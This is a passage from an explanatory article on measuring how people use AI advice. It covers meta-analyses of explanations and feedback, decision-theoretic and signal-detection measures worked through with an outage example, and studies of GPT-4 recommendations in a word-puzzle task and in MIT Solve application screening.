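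The result doesn't rule out an effect of explanations, because the analysis compares experiments with different tasks, participants and systems, and puts very different displays in the same category. For example, a path through a maze that people can check at a glance could help while a misleading heat map does harm, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

Average accuracy can also be the wrong measure. Vaccaro and colleagues note that a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate overall. A shop that scores its test in minutes of outage already accounts for this, as long as the test includes some very long outages.

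#### Explanations with feedback

A newer analysis of the same experiments, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), is more hopeful. It checked whether the experiments gave participants a chance to learn when to accept the AI's advice, and most didn't. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions where participants found out the right answer after each case.

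The table shows how people and AI together compared with the better of the two, in Hedges' g. The number of results is in brackets:

| | No feedback | Feedback after each case |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (272) | 0.12 (98) |
| Results with AI explanations | −0.31 (148) | 0.30 (24) |

Explanations were associated with worse results when people were never told who had been right, and apparently with better results when they were. Without explanations, this feedback made no clear difference. A plausible reason is that feedback helps people learn which kinds of reasons tend to accompany wrong answers. For example, an engineer who learns that three diagnoses based only on timing were wrong will check a fourth diagnosis of that kind more carefully.

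This evidence is still thin. The estimate of 0.30 comes from 24 results in at most ten papers, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have used easier tasks or clearer explanations. The direction of the effect stayed the same when Berger and colleagues adjusted for a dozen other features of the studies, one at a time, but they too call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

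A test should give people as much feedback as they will get at work. An engineer sees within the hour whether a repair has worked, while a doctor who decides that a mole is harmless may never learn whether that was right. If the test includes feedback, the researchers should also report results for the later cases separately, because an average over the whole session includes cases from before people had learned anything.

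### The best result the display allows

People may also do badly in an experiment because they lacked the information to do better. Berger and colleagues cite Jessica Hullman, Alex Kale and Jason Hartline, who argue that many experiments on AI advice have this flaw. In those experiments, even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answers from what was on the screen, so the poor scores are weak evidence of human bias.

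The remedy is to calculate what an ideal user could achieve. This user knows how likely each situation is, draws the right conclusion from everything on the screen and always takes the action with the lowest expected loss. If v stands for what the user sees, the ideal user's expected loss is:

Σ P(v) × [the lowest expected loss of any action, given v]

where the sum runs over everything the screen might show. In the outage example, an engineer who sees only the system's original estimate of 0.6 can do no better than 30 minutes, however carefully they think. If the screen also shows the old servers, the ideal loss is 16.2 minutes, the figure found earlier for an instant check of them. An experimenter can report how much of this 13.8-minute saving real engineers achieved.

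The benchmark also shows what a recommendation can contribute. If the screen already gives every probability and loss, an ideal user gains nothing from the words "roll back", because they could work that out themselves. When real people do better with the recommendation, it is helping them with the calculation or saving them time. But the benchmark doesn't account for time, so a screen that takes ten minutes to read could score very well and be useless during an outage.

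#### Two ways to fall short

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman (2024) use this idea to split a shortfall into two parts. One is the loss from following the system too often or too seldom, and the other is the loss from failing to tell when to follow it and when to overrule it.

Suppose the system has no data from the old servers and always recommends rolling back, while the engineers can see those servers. The old servers are failing in 42 of every 100 outages, and the engineers should overrule the system in those cases. They overrule it in only 20 of the 100, 15 with failing servers and 5 with healthy ones.

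| Engineers' behaviour | Average outage |
|---|---|
| Follow every recommendation | 30 minutes |
| Follow 80%, and overrule as above | 26.8 minutes |
| Follow 80%, but overrule only when the old servers are failing | 23.4 minutes |
| Overrule whenever the old servers are failing, and only then | 16.2 minutes |

The engineers lose about 7 minutes per outage by following the system too often (23.4 against 16.2) and about 3 more by sometimes overruling it in the wrong outages (26.8 against 23.4). Most of the loss would disappear if they were more willing to overrule the system when the old servers are failing. If the second loss were larger, the shop would do better to make the state of those servers easier to read. The shop could not work out which change to make from a single accuracy figure.

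To calculate the benchmark, the experimenter has to specify the losses and the probability of each situation. A shop can estimate these from its records. Nobody knows the best dose for treating sepsis, so a benchmark there would be only as accurate as the model used to calculate it.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory makes a similar separation for yes-or-no judgements, without a full model of the problem. Suppose engineers must say whether the release is at fault. The hit rate H is how often they say yes when it is, and the false-alarm rate F is how often they say yes when it isn't. Sensitivity is how well they tell the two situations apart, and the criterion is how much evidence they demand before saying yes:

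sensitivity = Z(H) − Z(F)

criterion = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

The function Z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. A criterion of 0 means the person favours neither yes nor no. A positive criterion means they are reluctant to say yes, and a negative one means they say yes readily.

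Suppose the shop tests its engineers on 100 outages, half of them caused by a faulty release:

| | Without the system | With an explained recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Sensitivity | 1.68 | 1.69 |
| Criterion | 0 | −0.43 |
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The engineers now need less evidence to blame the release. They miss 5 faulty releases instead of 10, but make 17 mistaken rollbacks instead of 10. Accuracy and sensitivity have hardly changed, so anyone who saw only those two measures would wrongly conclude that the system made no difference.

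Whether the lower criterion improves decisions depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In the outage example, a mistaken rollback adds 45 minutes and a missed faulty release adds 40, so the lower criterion increases the total extra time over the 100 outages from 850 minutes to 965. If a missed faulty release added 120 minutes instead, the lower criterion would reduce the total from 1,650 minutes to 1,365.

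In the standard version of the theory, the criterion that minimises the loss is:

best criterion = ln [(P(no) × loss from a false alarm) / (P(yes) × loss from a miss)] / sensitivity

Here P(yes) is the probability that the release is at fault and P(no) is the probability that it isn't. With the original losses, the best criterion is ln(45/40)/1.7, or about 0.07, which is close to the criterion the engineers used without the system. If a miss adds 120 minutes, the best criterion is about −0.58, and the engineers' shift to −0.43 brought them most of the way to that value.

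### Five ways to help with a word puzzle

Benk and Miller used these measures to look for effects that accuracy alone would not show. Their 290 participants, recruited online in the UK, saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some of the words were misleading, so participants could accept a false theme or miss a real one. If they said a theme was present, they also had to pick out the words that supported it. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were right 70% of the time.

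Each person did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without, in one of five groups. One group had no AI. The table shows how far the average criterion in each of the others differed from that group's:

| Help | Difference in criterion |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
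| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three groups with recommendations said yes on weaker evidence than the group without AI, and the shift was largest for those who also saw an explanation. Sensitivity, the ability to tell real themes from false ones, did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did accuracy. Sensitivity improved in every group between the first ten puzzles and the second ten, most of all among people who explored the evidence without a recommendation. People who saw a recommendation, alone or with an explanation, also became more willing to say yes over that time.

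Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and argue that interfaces should keep people's standards of evidence stable. But the shift may have improved some decisions, because the group without AI had a very high criterion, 1.16. If we assume a sensitivity of 1 for illustration, they would find only about 25% of the real themes and accept 5% of the false ones. Lowering the criterion by 0.34 would raise these figures to about 37% and 9%. If half the themes were real, accuracy would rise from 60% to 64%. People may have been reluctant to say yes because they had to pick out supporting words, in which case the recommendations could have corrected some of their excess caution.

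The shift may also have occurred simply because the AI recommended "present" more often than these cautious participants chose it. Anyone who followed the AI even occasionally would then answer "present" more often, which would lower their measured criterion even if they weighed the evidence as before. An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying how often the AI recommends "present".

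The results are less clear for the group given only evidence. Its difference of −0.09 had a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could be close to the −0.19 found for recommendations. Miller also proposed this kind of support, so an independent team should repeat the comparison.

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because people who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but a similar criterion. However, their participants were lay people, and knowing a lot about word puzzles is different from being a doctor or an engineer. Showing equal susceptibility would also require comparing how far each kind of help moved the criterion of more and less knowledgeable people, not just comparing their average criterion.

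These formulas also require enough cases. If an engineer recognises all five faulty releases in a short test, the researcher can't calculate the engineer's sensitivity without adjusting the rates, because Z(0) and Z(1) are infinite. A few dozen cases of each kind make this problem less likely and the estimates much steadier.

### Screening proposals with and without reasons

Both kinds of shift matter in a field experiment on applications to MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. MIT Solve receives thousands of applications a year and rejects about half in a first screening. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 of the 531 applications to the programme's 2024 health challenge. Of the screeners, 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates, and 156 were students.

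Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: no AI recommendation, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or that recommendation with a short written rationale. Each application had a time limit of two and a half minutes. GPT-4 recommended passing 20 applications and failing 28.

| | No recommendation | Recommendation | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI when it said pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
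| Matched the AI when it said fail | 38% | 60% | 65% |
| Matched the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |

The recommendations changed many decisions, and adding rationales changed only a few more. The effect of the rationales depended on which criterion GPT-4 cited for failing an application. MIT Solve regards some criteria as factual, such as whether a prototype exists, and rationales made no significant difference for these. Other criteria are subjective, such as whether the application is good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. When GPT-4 recommended failing an application on a subjective criterion, people followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale, and experts and students responded similarly.

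This fits the argument that explanations help people judge an answer only if people can use them to verify it. A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but has no similar way to check a fluent paragraph about quality. Screeners who clicked around the application more were more likely to overrule the AI when it failed an application on factual grounds, especially if they were given a rationale. Checking may have led them to disagree, or they may have already disagreed and looked for support.

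#### Were the rejections right?

People with either kind of AI help were about 9 percentage points more likely to fail an application. The table implies that, without recommendations, people failed only about 31% of applications, while MIT Solve usually rejects around half. The organisation may therefore have wanted some extra strictness. To judge that, the researchers needed a measure of which applications deserved to pass, and agreement with GPT-4 does not provide one.

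Later versions of the study compare the decisions with experts' assessments. In the abstract of one version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that people did better with either kind of AI help than without it, but that recommendations with rationales improved decisions no more than recommendations alone. They also warn there that rationales may lead people to reject promising but unconventional ideas.

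Press coverage of the newest version is less favourable to the rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that bare recommendations improved decisions, but recommendations with rationales did not. People given rationales rejected substantially more applications that the expert panel would have advanced. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's blog post, adds that the panel had four members and that people given rationales also let through fewer weak applications. Together, these results suggest that people given rationales applied a stricter standard for passing applications. Whether that is useful depends on whether a missed opportunity is worse than a wasted review.

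The accounts differ on whether people with rationales did better than people with no AI. They agree that rationales made people follow the AI more but did not improve decisions beyond what the recommendation alone achieved. A panel of four is also a limited standard, since experts often disagree about new ideas and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

The experiment had no group that saw rationales without a recommendation, so it can't show whether people would have used the rationales better if they had to decide for themselves. It also didn't test the screeners again later without AI. Unless an organisation using such a system checks some of the applications it rejects, it will see the weak projects it lets through but won't learn about the good ones it turned away. To keep measuring both kinds of mistake, it could send a random sample of rejected applications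 to the next stage without telling the judges which ones they are.
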